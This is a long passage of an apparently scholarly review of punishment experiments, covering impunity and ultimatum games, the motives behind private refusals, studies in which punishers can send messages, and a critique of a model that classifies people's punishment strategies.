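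Preset offers, which researchers write themselves, can make participants suspicious. Buskens and colleagues worry that people will then doubt whether their decisions affect a proposer's payoff. In an impunity game, such doubts should reduce refusals, because an unfair offer is hardly an insult if no one made it. Two of the experiments with high refusal rates used preset offers, but suspicion is unlikely to have raised those rates, unless some participants refused in order to show the researchers that they objected.

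People may also mind a low offer less if they expected it. In the later rounds of Bolton and Zwick's impunity game, responders saw only unequal offers. Takagishi and colleagues made half of their offers equal, so the unfair ones would have stood out more. But the mix was similar in Utrecht, where just over 40 per cent of offers were unfair, and refusals were still rare.

Repetition could also reduce refusals, since someone might turn down one bad offer on principle but not ten in a row. But the students in the scanner also played ten rounds, and they often refused. Unlike those students, the Utrecht responders kept switching between the two games, which would have made it obvious that refusing in the impunity game had no effect on the proposer. Bolton and Zwick's responders had no such contrast, so switching can't be the whole explanation.

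The strategy method, which asks participants how they would respond to every possible split, probably matters less. Ma and colleagues also gave their participants an unpaid questionnaire in this format. In the most private condition, 35.9 per cent refused 2 yuan in the questionnaire, close to the 31.3 per cent who refused real money by leaving it in the envelope.

An audience changed the refusal rate by more than 20 percentage points in Hefei, which could explain part of the variation between experiments. But in Utrecht, computers recorded every decision, and people seldom refused. Country doesn't fully explain the results either. The highest refusal rates come from Japan and China, but about a third of the Americans in the 2025 study demanded half in private. The two experiments with the fewest refusals both used real proposers and many rounds, so a good next step would be to vary these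 separately.

### Anger as a commitment

Yamagishi and colleagues explain private refusals by treating emotion as a commitment device. If everyone knows a woman gets angry at bad deals and turns them down even when it costs her money, people will offer her better terms. She couldn't get these terms by calmly threatening to refuse, because once a bad offer is on the table she would do better to take it. Anger makes the threat believable because it leads her to ignore the immediate consequences. But her anger can't protect her reputation if she drops it whenever nobody is looking. On this account, a private refusal is a loss that comes with being reliably angry. She doesn't need to be thinking about her reputation, as long as she is angry enough to disregard the money.

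If anger makes people ignore consequences, they should refuse about as often in private as in public. Yamagishi and colleagues found that they did, but Ma and colleagues found that people refused clearly less often once nobody could link a decision to a person. People should also refuse about as often when the proposer keeps his money as when he loses it, but no experiment found that. The Utrecht results are the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because responders were angrier in the impunity game but refused about a fifth as often.

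Buskens and colleagues also measured activity in the muscle people use to frown. Unfair offers made responders frown very slightly, but frowning didn't predict which offers they refused. This test covered only the ultimatum game, because the impunity game had too few refusals to analyse. The reports of anger also have a weakness, because responders gave them once all 48 rounds were over. Someone who had accepted ten bad offers might have been angry about having to accept them.

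The brain scans seem to support the emotional account. The right anterior insula, which other studies link to pain, disgust and anger, was more active when participants refused unfair offers than when they accepted them. Participants with more activity there also refused more often (a correlation of .62), but with only 15 people, this correlation is imprecise. Activity in a region involved in several feelings also doesn't show which one a person had, or whether that feeling caused the refusal.

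A weaker version of the theory fits better. Anger may push people towards refusing while most of them still consider what refusing would achieve. That would explain why some people refuse in private and why many more refuse when the proposer loses money or someone is watching. But this version drops the claim that anger overrides concern for consequences, which made the theory distinctive.

### A personal rule

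Some people may refuse because they have a rule against taking part in unfair deals. They could follow it calmly, as someone might return extra change to a shop that would never miss it.

Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara tested this idea in a second study with 1,030 people dividing 10 pence. They told half the participants to do what they thought was morally right.

| Average minimum acceptable offer (out of 10 pence) | No moral instruction | Moral instruction |
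|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 4.04 | 3.97 |
| Private impunity game | 3.39 | 4.23 |

The instruction to think about morality raised demands only in the impunity game, where the share of responders who asked for half rose from 37 to 56 per cent. These responders couldn't affect the proposer, so if they had cared only about the effect on him, the instruction should have made no difference. They seem to have thought it wrong to take a small share, or at least right to ask for a fair one.

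The result may partly reflect a wish to please the researchers. Telling people to do what is right suggests something is wrong with taking the money, and at these stakes they gave up very little by refusing it. The result shows that reminding responders of a moral rule can raise their demands, but it doesn't show that responders given no instruction were following one.

The first study asked people about their general moral views. Those with stronger moral views demanded somewhat more in both games, although the researchers had expected a stronger link in the impunity game. In an unplanned analysis, people who emphasised care and fairness demanded less in the impunity game, while those who emphasised loyalty, authority and purity demanded more. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara suggest that those who emphasised care and fairness may have realised that refusing would cost the proposer nothing.

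A rule might also explain why some people refuse offers that favour them. In the most private condition of the Hefei questionnaire, 26.1 per cent refused 9 yuan out of 10, while only 7.6 per cent refused an equal split. Anger is an unlikely reason to refuse a generous offer, but a person who believes in equal shares might turn down 9 yuan as well as 2. However, the answers didn't cost participants any money, and a refusal didn't give the proposer any more, so some of those who refused may have misunderstood.

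### Self-respect

A responder may also refuse because taking the money would feel humiliating. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* describes a low offer as an insult because it implies that the proposer thinks the responder will put up with it. In a private impunity game, a low offer need not imply this, since the proposer doesn't have to consider what she will put up with. The offer may still suggest to her that he doesn't care what she gets, and she may not want to go along with that.

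Self-respect is hard to distinguish from a personal rule, because both predict that people will refuse low offers in private. One way to separate them is to have a computer pick the 80:20 split, so that nobody has insulted the responder. Someone protecting her self-respect can then take the 20 without embarrassment, while someone whose rule forbids unequal shares should still refuse. But if her rule is only against rewarding or joining in other people's unfairness, she too can accept. In that case, the experimenter could, for example, let her accept or refuse a proposer's unfair offer to a third person. Self-respect gives her no reason to refuse on somebody else's behalf, but a rule against unfair deals might.

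Self-respect could explain some of the existing results. The students in Hefei refused more often in front of an experimenter, as people might if they didn't want to be seen accepting a small sum, but that is closer to pride in front of others than to private self-respect. The 31.3 per cent who refused when nobody could identify them are better evidence of private self-respect, but a personal rule would explain their refusals equally well. Self-respect doesn't explain refusals of generous offers as easily, unless people saw the extra money as charity.

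### Confusion

Some people may refuse because they don't understand that the proposer keeps his money. The mistake is easy to make because in ordinary bargaining, as in the ultimatum game, both sides lose if a deal falls through.

Ma and colleagues compared their refusal rates with zero. Refusals of an equal split are a better baseline, because someone who refuses one gives up money without any unfairness to object to. In the study's most private questionnaire condition, refusals rose from 7.6 per cent for an equal split to 35.9 per cent for 2 yuan, so carelessness can't explain most refusals of the low offer. *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games*, which repeated and varied Bolton and Zwick's experiment, also found that almost nobody refused an equal split.

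This baseline misses participants who think they are playing an ultimatum game, because they will accept 5 yuan and refuse 2, just like someone who refuses on principle. To detect them, the experimenter has to ask what the proposer will receive if they refuse. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara let people take part only if they answered every question about the rules correctly, and about a third still demanded half. Misunderstanding the rules is therefore unlikely to explain most of those demands, although people can pass a quiz and then fall back on habit.

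A few of the Utrecht responders apparently tended to refuse, either because they meant to or because they kept misunderstanding the game. The low overall rate could still consist entirely of slips, since 6.5 per cent is no higher than the share who refused equal splits in Hefei, but the refusals were not spread evenly. About 40 of the Utrecht responders wore electrodes, and eight of them made all 24 of that group's refusals in the impunity game. If those refusals had been random slips, we would expect about 18 people to have made at least one.

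### Refusing money and punishing people

Refusing an offer in an impunity game harms only the person who refuses, so it may have a different cause from punishment. Someone might turn down money she considers tainted but never pay to hurt anyone. Accepting 20 points is also no evidence that a person lacks a desire for revenge, because refusing them wouldn't hurt the proposer.

We can't measure retribution by subtracting the refusal rate in the impunity game from the rate in the ultimatum game. The difference in Utrecht was about 27 percentage points, but letting the proposer keep his money removes the chance to close the gap in payoffs or satisfy spite, as well as the chance to take revenge. It also removes a faint signal to the proposer. Buskens and colleagues acknowledge that refusals in their ultimatum game lowered the proposer's final total, so responders could have hoped he would notice.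 They tentatively favour reciprocity over inequity aversion, partly because responders kept frowning after a refusal had made the payoffs equal. But their experiment wasn't designed to separate the two, and a frown that lasts a few seconds is weak evidence about why someone refused.

Someone who refuses in private out of self-respect may refuse in an ultimatum game mainly for revenge, which the private game does not allow. So if 35 per cent refuse in private and 65 per cent refuse in the ultimatum game, it does not follow that about half of ultimatum refusals have nothing to do with harming the proposer. Having the same people play both games would show whether the same individuals refuse, but not whether they have the same reason each time.

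Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, wanted to put an ultimatum game into everyday stories. They found it extremely difficult to explain convincingly why the proposer would lose his share if the offer was refused, so they let him keep it, which made their "ultimatum game" an impunity game. Among the instruction-trained versions of GPT-3, an early family of language models, the larger ones recommended refusing stingy offers more often. This suggests that they had learned a norm about which offers people should turn down, but it doesn't show whether they would harm the proposer if they could.

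To test whether the motives behind private refusals also affect punishment, an experimenter could add a fine of zero to the taking game. A victim could pay 10 pence to register a punishment that takes nothing from the thief, who never hears about it. Paying would be purely symbolic because the victim, unlike a responder in an impunity game, has no unfair offer to refuse. If few victims paid but many people refused unfair offers in private, the refusals would probably come more from not wanting the money than from wanting to punish.

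## Adding messages to test whether punishers want to be understood

Targets learn something from most punishment, unlike from a private refusal in an impunity game, and in many laboratory games players have no other way to communicate with them. A player who punishes partly to communicate should punish less when she has a cheaper way to express herself.

Suppose a punisher spends 5 tokens on punishment when she can't write to the offender and 3 when she can. The message has replaced 2 tokens of punishment, which suggests that part of her motive was expressive. The remaining 3 tokens could also be partly expressive, because a short note may be a poor outlet for strong feelings. And the 2 tokens may have been partly meant to deter, since a written reprimand can also change how someone behaves.

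### Writing to the proposer

Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, tested this with 296 students at George Mason University in Virginia. Each pair played one ultimatum game over $20. In 86 pairs, the responder could also write the proposer a free message on a card, which he received with her decision. The other 62 pairs had no cards.

| Share offered to the responder | Refused, no message possible | Refused, message possible |
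|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 10% | About 10% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 (50%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| 10% | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| 20% or less, combined | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |

Proposers knew about the cards, and some might have raised their offers to avoid a scolding. The remaining low offers would then have come from people who cared unusually little about being scolded. But offers were similar in the two conditions, so this probably didn't affect the comparison.

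Of the 19 responders who were offered 20 per cent or less, 15 wrote something negative on their cards, according to student raters who didn't know what the offers had been. Some accepted the money while writing that they should have refused it. One told the proposer, "You are lucky I'm broke!"

The numbers are small, with seven refusals against three at an offer of 20 per cent. For all low offers combined, Xiao and Houser report p = .04, but they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .08.

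Even if the effect is real, it has several possible explanations. A responder may feel better once she has written down her anger, or she may consider a rebuke punishment enough. Xiao and Houser also suggest that she may not want to look as if she accepts an inferior position by taking $4, and that a message lets her take the money and deny this. Other responders seemed to want to teach the proposer something; one advised him to treat others as he would want to be treated.

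### Disapproval without a fine

Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, compared fines with disapproval alone. Students at Purdue University in Indiana and at a university in Lyon played three sets of ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with the same 20 tokens and 0.4 return as in Zurich. In the second set, they could give one another up to ten points after seeing everyone's contributions. In some groups, points cost the giver money and each took 10 per cent of the target's earnings. In others, points were free and took nothing, and the instructions described them as a way to express disapproval.

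| Average contribution in fixed groups (out of 20) | First ten rounds, no points | Next ten rounds, with points |
|---|---|---|
| Points that fined the target | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Points that only showed disapproval | 6.6 | 9.0 |

At first, disapproval raised contributions about as much as fines did, but fines worked better by the end. Disapproval seemed to work better on people who would meet again. When groups changed every round, contributions averaged only 5.0 with disapproval points.

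Players expressed disapproval of much the same people as they fined. They gave someone more points the further that person's contribution fell below the group average or below their own. The exception was that low contributors were more likely than other players to punish high contributors when points cut earnings. This pattern mostly disappeared when points left earnings unchanged, as we would expect if the low contributors had been acting out of spite, because a spiteful player has no reason to give points that do no damage.

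The experiment shows that people will express disapproval when it is free. It doesn't show that disapproval replaces punishment, because no group had both options. In the fixed groups, a disapproval point could also serve as a warning. Someone who objected to a low contribution in round 12 may have hoped for a higher one in round 13.

Disapproval was also weaker than a fine when it came from one person. Players who received even one point of fines tended to contribute more in the next round. With disapproval, contributions rose on average only after a player received more than 15 of the possible 30 points, which is more than any one critic could give. A punisher who only wants the target to take notice may still prefer a fine if she thinks one person's complaint will have little effect.

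A fine can itself be a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on how people interpret punishment. Participants expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred the harmless ones. They also tried to work out what the punisher meant, and expected people to learn more from a punishment whose meaning was easy to grasp. The results from Purdue and Lyon suggest that these expectations are too optimistic about harmless punishment over ten rounds. The findings still support the idea behind the message experiments, that a player who pays to fine someone may do so to communicate something.

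### Venting, being understood and teaching a norm

A player who sends an angry note might want to vent, to make the offender understand why she is angry, or to teach him a norm. An experimenter can separate these aims by varying whether anyone reads the note, what explanation it contains, and when it arrives.

| Aim | What the punisher needs | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Venting | To put her feelings into words | A message that nobody will read, compared with no message |
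| Being understood | The offender knows why she punished him | A message that gives the reason, compared with one that reports only the punishment, when he has no more decisions to make |
| Teaching a norm | The offender learns the rule and follows it | The same explanation, delivered before his next decision or after his last one |

Teaching a norm overlaps with deterrence, because it succeeds only if somebody behaves differently later. The desire to be understood can be satisfied even if nobody's behavior changes. In many revenge stories, for example, the avenger takes great risks to explain himself to a villain who dies moments later.

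### Messages that nobody reads

In *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2023) separated venting from communication. Participants played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Each game appeared to be with a different person, but a computer made the partners' choices. After each game, participants could take money from their partner, paying 1 cent for every 10 cents taken.

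In the first experiment, with 203 people, half rated their feelings on picture scales before deciding whether to punish, and believed that their partner would see the ratings. They were slightly less likely than people who gave no ratings to punish a partner who had exploited them. The second experiment, with 1,681 people, used emojis. Participants either sent an emoji to their partner, saved one privately or did neither. Sending an emoji again slightly reduced the punishment of exploitation, but saving one privately didn't.

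Philippsen and colleagues conclude that people punish partly to communicate their feelings, and that venting in private is no substitute. People who saved private emojis cooperated less and were slightly more inclined to punish regardless of what their partner had done, perhaps because the question made them dwell on their feelings.

However, an emoji is a limited way to vent. After a partner had defected, the most common choice was the neutral face (25 per cent), followed by the angry one (20 per cent), so many participants may have had little anger to express. Philippsen and colleagues describe an earlier public goods experiment, by Dickinson and Masclet, in which people did punish less after writing messages they knew nobody would receive. Writing out a complaint may relieve anger better than clicking on a face. It also takes longer, so the comparison group should wait for the same time,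 in case waiting alone calms people down.

### Giving up some punishment to explain it

In *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020) made people choose between a harsher punishment and one that came with an explanation.

In the first experiment, 194 people online imagined that another person had left them with 85 per cent of a shared job for the same pay, and was about to get a surprise bonus of $1. Participants could cut the bonus by any amount and send one of four ready-made messages, or none. About 87 per cent cut the bonus, and 40 per cent took away the whole dollar. Of those who cut it, 63 per cent sent a message that gave the reason, while only 8 per cent sent one that revealed the cut without explaining it.

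People who took away the whole dollar were even more likely to give the reason (72 per cent). Of the 25 who did not reduce the bonus, only three sent a complaint. When people could punish and explain for free, most did both. To find out how much they valued the explanation, Molnar and colleagues had to make them give something up for it.

Their main experiment did this with real money. It paired people online, and one of each pair, the allocator, divided 50 tedious tasks between the two. Each would earn $1.50 whatever the split. The allocator could only choose between giving the recipient 40 tasks and giving her 45. Recipients didn't know this, so they all saw what looked like a very unfair choice.

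The recipient then learned that she and the allocator would each get a surprise bonus of $1. She could leave the allocator's bonus alone, cut it by 50 cents or cut it by 90 cents, at no cost to herself. If she cut it by 90 cents, he received the remaining 10 cents without learning that there had been more. Only the 50-cent cut could come with a message, and the message depended on the condition. The table shows what the 805 recipients chose.

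| What a 50-cent cut told the allocator | No cut | 50-cent cut | 90-cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| His bonus was 50 cents smaller | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| The cut, and that he had been unfair | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| The cut, the reason, and that his partner had decided on it | 32% | 34% | 34% |

Adding the reason raised the share who chose the 50-cent cut from 26 to 41 per cent. The 50-cent cut already came with a message in the second condition, so the appeal of sending a message of any kind can't explain the increase. The share who cut nothing hardly changed, while the share who cut 90 cents fell from 42 to 25 per cent. So about one recipient in six was willing to give up 40 cents of punishment to make the allocator understand why he had lost money.

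This made punishment only slightly milder, reducing the average cut from about 51 cents to 43. Most people who wanted to punish still did so, and a quarter of all recipients still chose the heaviest cut over explaining themselves.

The share of recipients who wanted the message fell from 41 to 34 per cent when it also revealed who had made the cut. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but it fits the imaginary case, in which about a quarter of those who gave a reason left out who was responsible. Some people apparently want the offender to know why he is being punished but would rather not tell him who is punishing him.

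### Suffering and deterrence as explanations

To test whether explanations appeal to punishers because they hurt the offender more, Molnar and colleagues asked recipients how the allocator would feel about each option, on a scale from −100 (very bad) to 100 (very good). The average rating for the 50-cent cut was about −43 when he learned only of the cut and about −45 when he also learned the reason. Recipients therefore didn't expect the explanation to add to his suffering.

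Molnar and colleagues also asked recipients whether each option would make the allocator treat other people better or worse in future. Recipients thought the 50-cent cut would improve his behaviour if he knew about it, and those who expected more improvement were more likely to choose it. Adjusting for these expectations reduced the effect of adding an explanation from 15.0 to 12.4 percentage points. By this estimate, the hope of improving his behaviour accounts for only about a sixth of the effect.

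The true share could be larger. One answer on a scale measures a motive only roughly, so adjusting for it usually removes only part of the motive's influence. Recipients also answered after they had chosen, so some may have been justifying their choice. In a longer version of *It's Not About the Money. It's About Sending a Message!* (2020), Molnar and colleagues conclude only that deterrence can't be the whole explanation.

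A more direct test would vary whether the allocator was about to divide tasks with somebody else or had finished, and would tell recipients which was true. If both groups chose the explanation equally often, they couldn't be choosing it to improve his behaviour in the experiment.

### Two meanings of "retribution"

Molnar and colleagues found very little evidence of pure retribution, while Crockett and colleagues found that people would pay for it. Much of this disagreement comes from how they define retribution. Crockett and colleagues call it retribution when someone pays to reduce an offender's earnings for what he did, even if he never finds out. Molnar and colleagues define it as wanting the offender to suffer, and he can't suffer over a loss he doesn't know about. They classify secretly reducing his earnings as "distributive justice", the wish to restore a fair division.

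In their own data, 63 per cent of recipients still cut the allocator's bonus when he would learn nothing. Some of them may have wanted retribution in Crockett and colleagues' sense, but the experiment can't show how many. A recipient who had to do 40 of the 50 tasks for the same pay might cut the allocator's bonus just to bring his pay into line with his work. Others might cut it for no particular reason, since it was free. A condition in which a computer divided the tasks would show how many people cut the bonus because they blamed the allocator.

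Molnar and colleagues found that telling the allocator about the cut, without giving a reason, led few more people to choose it. The share who chose the 50-cent cut rose from 20 to 26 per cent, which wasn't significant, though with about 200 people in each condition the true rise could be as large as 14 points. Among the 242 recipients who said they had felt angry, the share rose from 16 to 29 per cent, also not significant, and then to 51 per cent when the allocator was given the reason too. Angry people may therefore partly want to make the offender suffer, but they seem to care at least as much that he knows why.

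In the trust game, punishers spent more when the punishment was open. The trustee knew how much he had returned, so learning of the punishment also told him the likely reason for it. The results of Molnar and colleagues make it less likely that punishers spent the extra money mainly to hurt his feelings.

### Getting an answer

A punisher who sends an explanation doesn't know whether the offender has accepted it. In an experiment described by the magazine The Psychologist, students who took revenge on a partner tended to feel more satisfied if the partner's reply suggested he had seen his mistake. But students whose partner lost money by chance felt just as satisfied as those who could take revenge, so seeing the partner lose money also seemed to matter.

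Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues found that victims were more satisfied when the offender replied by admitting he had been wrong and promising not to do it again than when he replied by expressing respect for them. Because the admission came with a promise, we can't tell whether victims valued being understood or expected better behaviour. Satisfaction afterwards is also only indirect evidence of a motive, since people can enjoy an apology they weren't seeking when they punished.

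Molnar and colleagues' research included a study of nearly 100 revenge stories posted online, according to Chicago Booth Review's *What Revenge Seekers Are Really After*. The best predictor of a story's views and upvotes was whether the offender learned why he was being punished. Views and upvotes reflect what readers enjoy, which may differ from what the avengers wanted.

### Designing a message condition

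The experimenter first has to decide what people give up when they send a message instead of punishing. In Xiao and Houser's game, a responder could keep her $4 by writing a complaint instead of refusing the offer. Molnar and colleagues made punishment free, so recipients who chose a message gave up only the chance to reduce someone else's payoff. Their results show how people trade punishment against explanation, but not how much of their own money they would spend on either. Charging a small fee for each, and varying it, would show both.

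In the main experiment by Molnar and colleagues, people could send an explanation only if they also cut the bonus, and not if they chose the heaviest cut. The experiment therefore couldn't show how many people would have been content just to complain. Offering the same message with every level of punishment, including none, would answer this, and the results could then be compared with those from people who can't send a message.

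Ready-made messages keep the content the same for everyone, so researchers can add one piece of information at a time. But the wording can also influence what people choose to say. A recipient who reads that she can tell the allocator he was "unfair" may prefer that accusation to anything she would have written herself. Free text avoids this problem and shows what people want to say, but a single note can combine an insult, an explanation and a lesson. One solution is to collect free messages in a first study and use the most common ones in a second.

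Messages may also deter in ways the experimenter can't fully control. Delivering them after the offender's last decision prevents them from affecting the game, but they could still influence how he behaves outside it. In *Undoing harm* (Mott and Solomon, 2025), participants' predictions of whether an offender would improve depended on what he believed about his punishment, even when he was wrong. A punisher who wants to reform someone therefore has good reason to care about the explanation as well as the fine.

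A punisher may also doubt that the offender will accept her message. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) found in *What people learn from punishment* that the same punishment can teach some observers a norm and lead others to question the punisher's legitimacy. Experimenters should therefore ask punishers what they expect the offender to learn. A punisher who expects him to dismiss her message as resentment may not send it, even if she wants him to understand.

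Finally, the experimenter can pair a message with a hidden fine. The offender learns nothing from a hidden fine, so people can't be using it to communicate. If they still spend less on hidden fines when they can send him a complaint, the fine must have been meeting some other need that the complaint also meets. They may have wanted to vent, or imagining him reading the complaint may have satisfied some of their wish to hurt him. Adding a condition where the complaint isn't sent would help to distinguish these explanations, because writing it could relieve their anger but couldn't hurt him.

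## Combining the conditions and estimating each motive

Each change described so far takes away some reasons to punish and leaves others. Hiding a fine from the offender, for example, rules out a wish to teach him a lesson, but not revenge or inequity aversion. A single comparison therefore divides the motives into those that predict less punishment after the change and those that don't, but it can't separate the motives within either group.

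Comparing one-shot and repeated games is not enough to isolate retribution, because people who dislike inequality have as much reason to punish in either. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* notes that researchers have traditionally treated punishment in one-shot games as evidence of retribution, since the offender has no later round in which to behave better.

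Experiments can separate the motives by giving people several games in which each motive predicts a different pattern of choices. Three yes-or-no decisions can produce only eight patterns, so distinguishing nine strategies takes at least four decisions, which can produce sixteen. Four would be enough in principle, but some strategies would then differ in only one decision, and a single mistaken choice could make one strategy look like another.

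### Six games and nine strategies

Claessens and colleagues used six one-shot games, all variations on the taking game. Their samples were chosen to represent each country and, after exclusions, contained 1,014 people in the United Kingdom and 996 in the United States. In each game, participants decided whether to punish another player if he took 20 pence and whether to punish him if he did nothing. Each person therefore made twelve decisions, with 4,096 possible patterns.

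The table shows which thefts people would punish under five of the strategies. Punishing costs 10 pence and destroys 30, except in the equal-fee game, where it destroys 10. In the computer game, a computer decides whether the other player takes the money.

| Game | Participant–thief after the theft | Deterrent | Norm-enforcing | Revenge | Avoid disadvantage | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
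| Advantage | 50–30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Equality | 50–50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Computer | 50–50 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Equal-fee | 50–50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Disadvantage | 50–70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third-party | 100–90 (victim has 50) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

People using these five strategies never punish a player who took nothing. There are four other strategies. People who seek an advantage punish theft in the equality and computer games, where a fine puts them ahead. Competitive people punish everyone, whether or not they stole, except in the equal-fee game, where punishing wouldn't improve their own position. Antisocial people punish only those who took nothing, and the last group never punishes.

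One of the predictions about competitive people is doubtful. In the advantage game, a player who doesn't steal has only 10 pence, so he can't lose 30 unless the fine is also taken from his other earnings. If he loses only 10, the participant's lead stays at 60 pence and a competitive person has no reason to pay.

### What people chose

Claessens and colleagues first counted the people whose twelve decisions all matched a strategy.

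| Strategy | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | 426 (42.0%) | 447 (44.9%) |
| Avoid disadvantage | 67 (6.6%) | 62 (6.2%) |
| Egalitarian | 65 (6.4%) | 71 (7.1%) |
| Norm-enforcing | 8 (0.8%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| Deterrent | 9 (0.9%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Revenge | 6 (0.6%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Seek advantage or competitive | 5 (0.5%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Antisocial | 0 | 0 |
| No exact match | 428 (42.2%) | 388 (39.0%) |

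Of the 321 people who punished at least once and matched a strategy, 265 matched one of the two based on inequality. Another 816 punishers matched no strategy exactly. Some of their patterns were common enough to look deliberate, such as punishing every theft in all six games, punishing everybody in every game, or punishing only the theft from a third party.

People who never punish may still want to. About 72 per cent of those who never punished agreed that they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free. Agreement with this statement was low across the whole sample, though, so many of these non-punishers may have had only a weak wish to punish. A larger fine for the same fee might have moved some of them into another row of the table.

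### Classifying one person

Exact matching treats a person who slips once like a person who chooses at random. A better method allows for mistakes and calculates how probable someone's choices would be under each strategy. Claessens and colleagues assumed that people depart from their strategy in 5 per cent of decisions. This is reasonable, since the estimated error rates range from 3 to 14 per cent in James Bland's *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation*, which analyses an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

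Take a woman who punishes theft in the disadvantage and third-party games and otherwise punishes nobody.

| Strategy | Decisions that match | Probability of her twelve choices |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 12 | 0.95¹² = 0.540 |
| Avoid disadvantage | 11 | 0.95¹¹ × 0.05 = 0.028 |
| Never punish | 10 | 0.95¹⁰ × 0.05² = 0.0015 |
| Norm-enforcing | 9 | 0.95⁹ × 0.05³ = 0.00008 |

Each mismatch replaces a factor of 0.95 with 0.05, which makes the choices 19 times less likely. Her choices are therefore 19 times more likely under the egalitarian strategy than under avoiding disadvantage, and 361 times more likely than under never punishing.

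To say which strategy she probably follows, we also need to know how common each one is. If we use the proportions of exact matches as a rough guide, the probability that she is an egalitarian is about 94 per cent. The answer is less clear for a woman who punishes only the theft in the disadvantage game. Her choices are 19 times as likely if she avoids disadvantage as if she never punishes and made one mistake. But nearly seven times as many people never punish as avoid disadvantage, so the odds that she avoids disadvantage are only about 3 to 1.

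At an error rate of 5 per cent, we should expect one person who punishes by mistake in the disadvantage game only for every 19 people who never punish and make no mistakes. The "never punish" row has 873 people, so mistakes would account for about 46 of the 129 people who seem to avoid disadvantage, which is more than a third. At an error rate of 3 per cent, they would still account for about 27.

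Mistakes could also explain many of the people who fitted none of the nine strategies. If everyone followed one of these strategies but made a mistake in 5 per cent of decisions, only 54 per cent of people would get through all twelve decisions without a mistake.

### Whole patterns and separate rates

Claessens and colleagues used this error rate in a statistical model that estimates how many people follow each strategy, counting random choice as a tenth strategy. Never punishing was again the most common, followed by the egalitarian strategy. Norm enforcement and seeking an advantage came next, with higher estimates than the competitive and antisocial strategies. The model couldn't rank the rest. The estimates didn't differ between the two countries.

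The ranking is odd in one respect, because only two people out of 2,010 fitted the advantage-seeking strategy exactly. The published equation suggests why. It gives the probability of punishment in decision *j* as

θⱼ = Σₛ *p*ₛ · Pr(punish | *s*, *j*)

where *p*ₛ is the share of people who follow strategy *s*. The last term is 0.95 if the strategy calls for punishment in that decision, 0.05 if it doesn't and 0.5 for random choice. Every participant in a country then has the same θⱼ, and the equation treats her twelve decisions as unrelated.

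If the code follows this equation, the model uses only the rate of punishment in each decision and ignores which decisions came from the same person. It never makes the comparison in the example above. A model that did would multiply the probabilities of each person's decisions under one strategy before averaging over strategies, as Bland does:

*L* = ∏ᵢ Σₛ *p*ₛ · 0.95^(*m*ᵢₛ) · 0.05^(12 − *m*ᵢₛ)

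Here *m*ᵢₛ is the number of person *i*'s decisions that match strategy *s*. Claessens and colleagues used the statistical software Stan. *Vectorizing mixtures*, part of a guide to that software, gives both kinds of formula and warns that they define different models.

The simpler equation may come from a setting where the difference doesn't matter. Claessens and colleagues cite a similar model in a textbook by Richard McElreath. *Generalized Linear Madness* describes how he applied that model to 629 children who each chose one of three colours, perhaps by copying the majority or the first child they saw. Because each child chose only once, the data contained no pattern across a child's choices that the simpler equation could miss.

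With twelve choices, looking only at punishment rates loses a lot of information. Suppose half of a population enforces norms and the other half avoids disadvantage. If nobody makes mistakes, everyone punishes theft in the disadvantage game, nobody does in the computer game, and half do in each of the other four. A population split evenly between deterrents and egalitarians would produce the same rates in all twelve decisions, so no amount of data on rates could tell the two populations apart. Only the model's starting assumptions could favour one over the other. Individual patterns of choices would separate them, because norm-enforcers punish five thefts and egalitarians punish two.

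The same problem probably explains why support for the egalitarian strategy fell, and support for avoiding disadvantage rose, when Claessens and colleagues added a strategy of punishing only in the third-party game. A population split between people who punish only in the disadvantage game and people who punish only in the third-party game has the same punishment rates as one split between egalitarians and people who never punish. The exact counts don't have this weakness, and they show that 136 people punished both thefts and nothing else.

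Claessens and colleagues checked their model on simulated data and recovered the frequencies they had put in. But one successful simulation doesn't show that the model would recover other mixtures. A harder test would simulate the two populations above and see whether the model could distinguish them. Anyone reanalysing the public data should also confirm that the code matches the equation, and fit the version of the model that uses whole patterns.

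The comparison with people's stated reasons depends on the same model. Stated reasons predicted the matching strategy for norm enforcement, equality, seeking an advantage, never punishing and choosing at random, but not clearly for avoiding disadvantage. A shortage of people can't fully explain that exception, because 129 people fitted the strategy exactly. People who said they chose at random also tended to say they wanted to punish players who had done no harm (a correlation of .58). Some of them may have had several reasons, or may have answered the questions carelessly too.

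### Deterrence, revenge and the computer

All the games were one-shot, and none hid the punishment from the target. The deterrent and revenge strategies therefore differ in only one of the twelve decisions, whether to punish a theft that the computer chose. Claessens and colleagues expect someone who wants revenge to punish it, because the other player still took her money. Crockett and colleagues expect the opposite, because they define retribution as applying only to intentional acts.

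Changing the definition changes the count without changing anybody's behaviour.

| Thefts punished | People | Label in the study | If retribution requires intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five from the participant, including the computer's choice | 11 | Revenge | Not retribution |
| The four deliberate ones from the participant | 15 | Deterrent | Deterrence or retribution |
| Those four and the one from a third party | 24 | Norm-enforcing | Norm enforcement or retribution |

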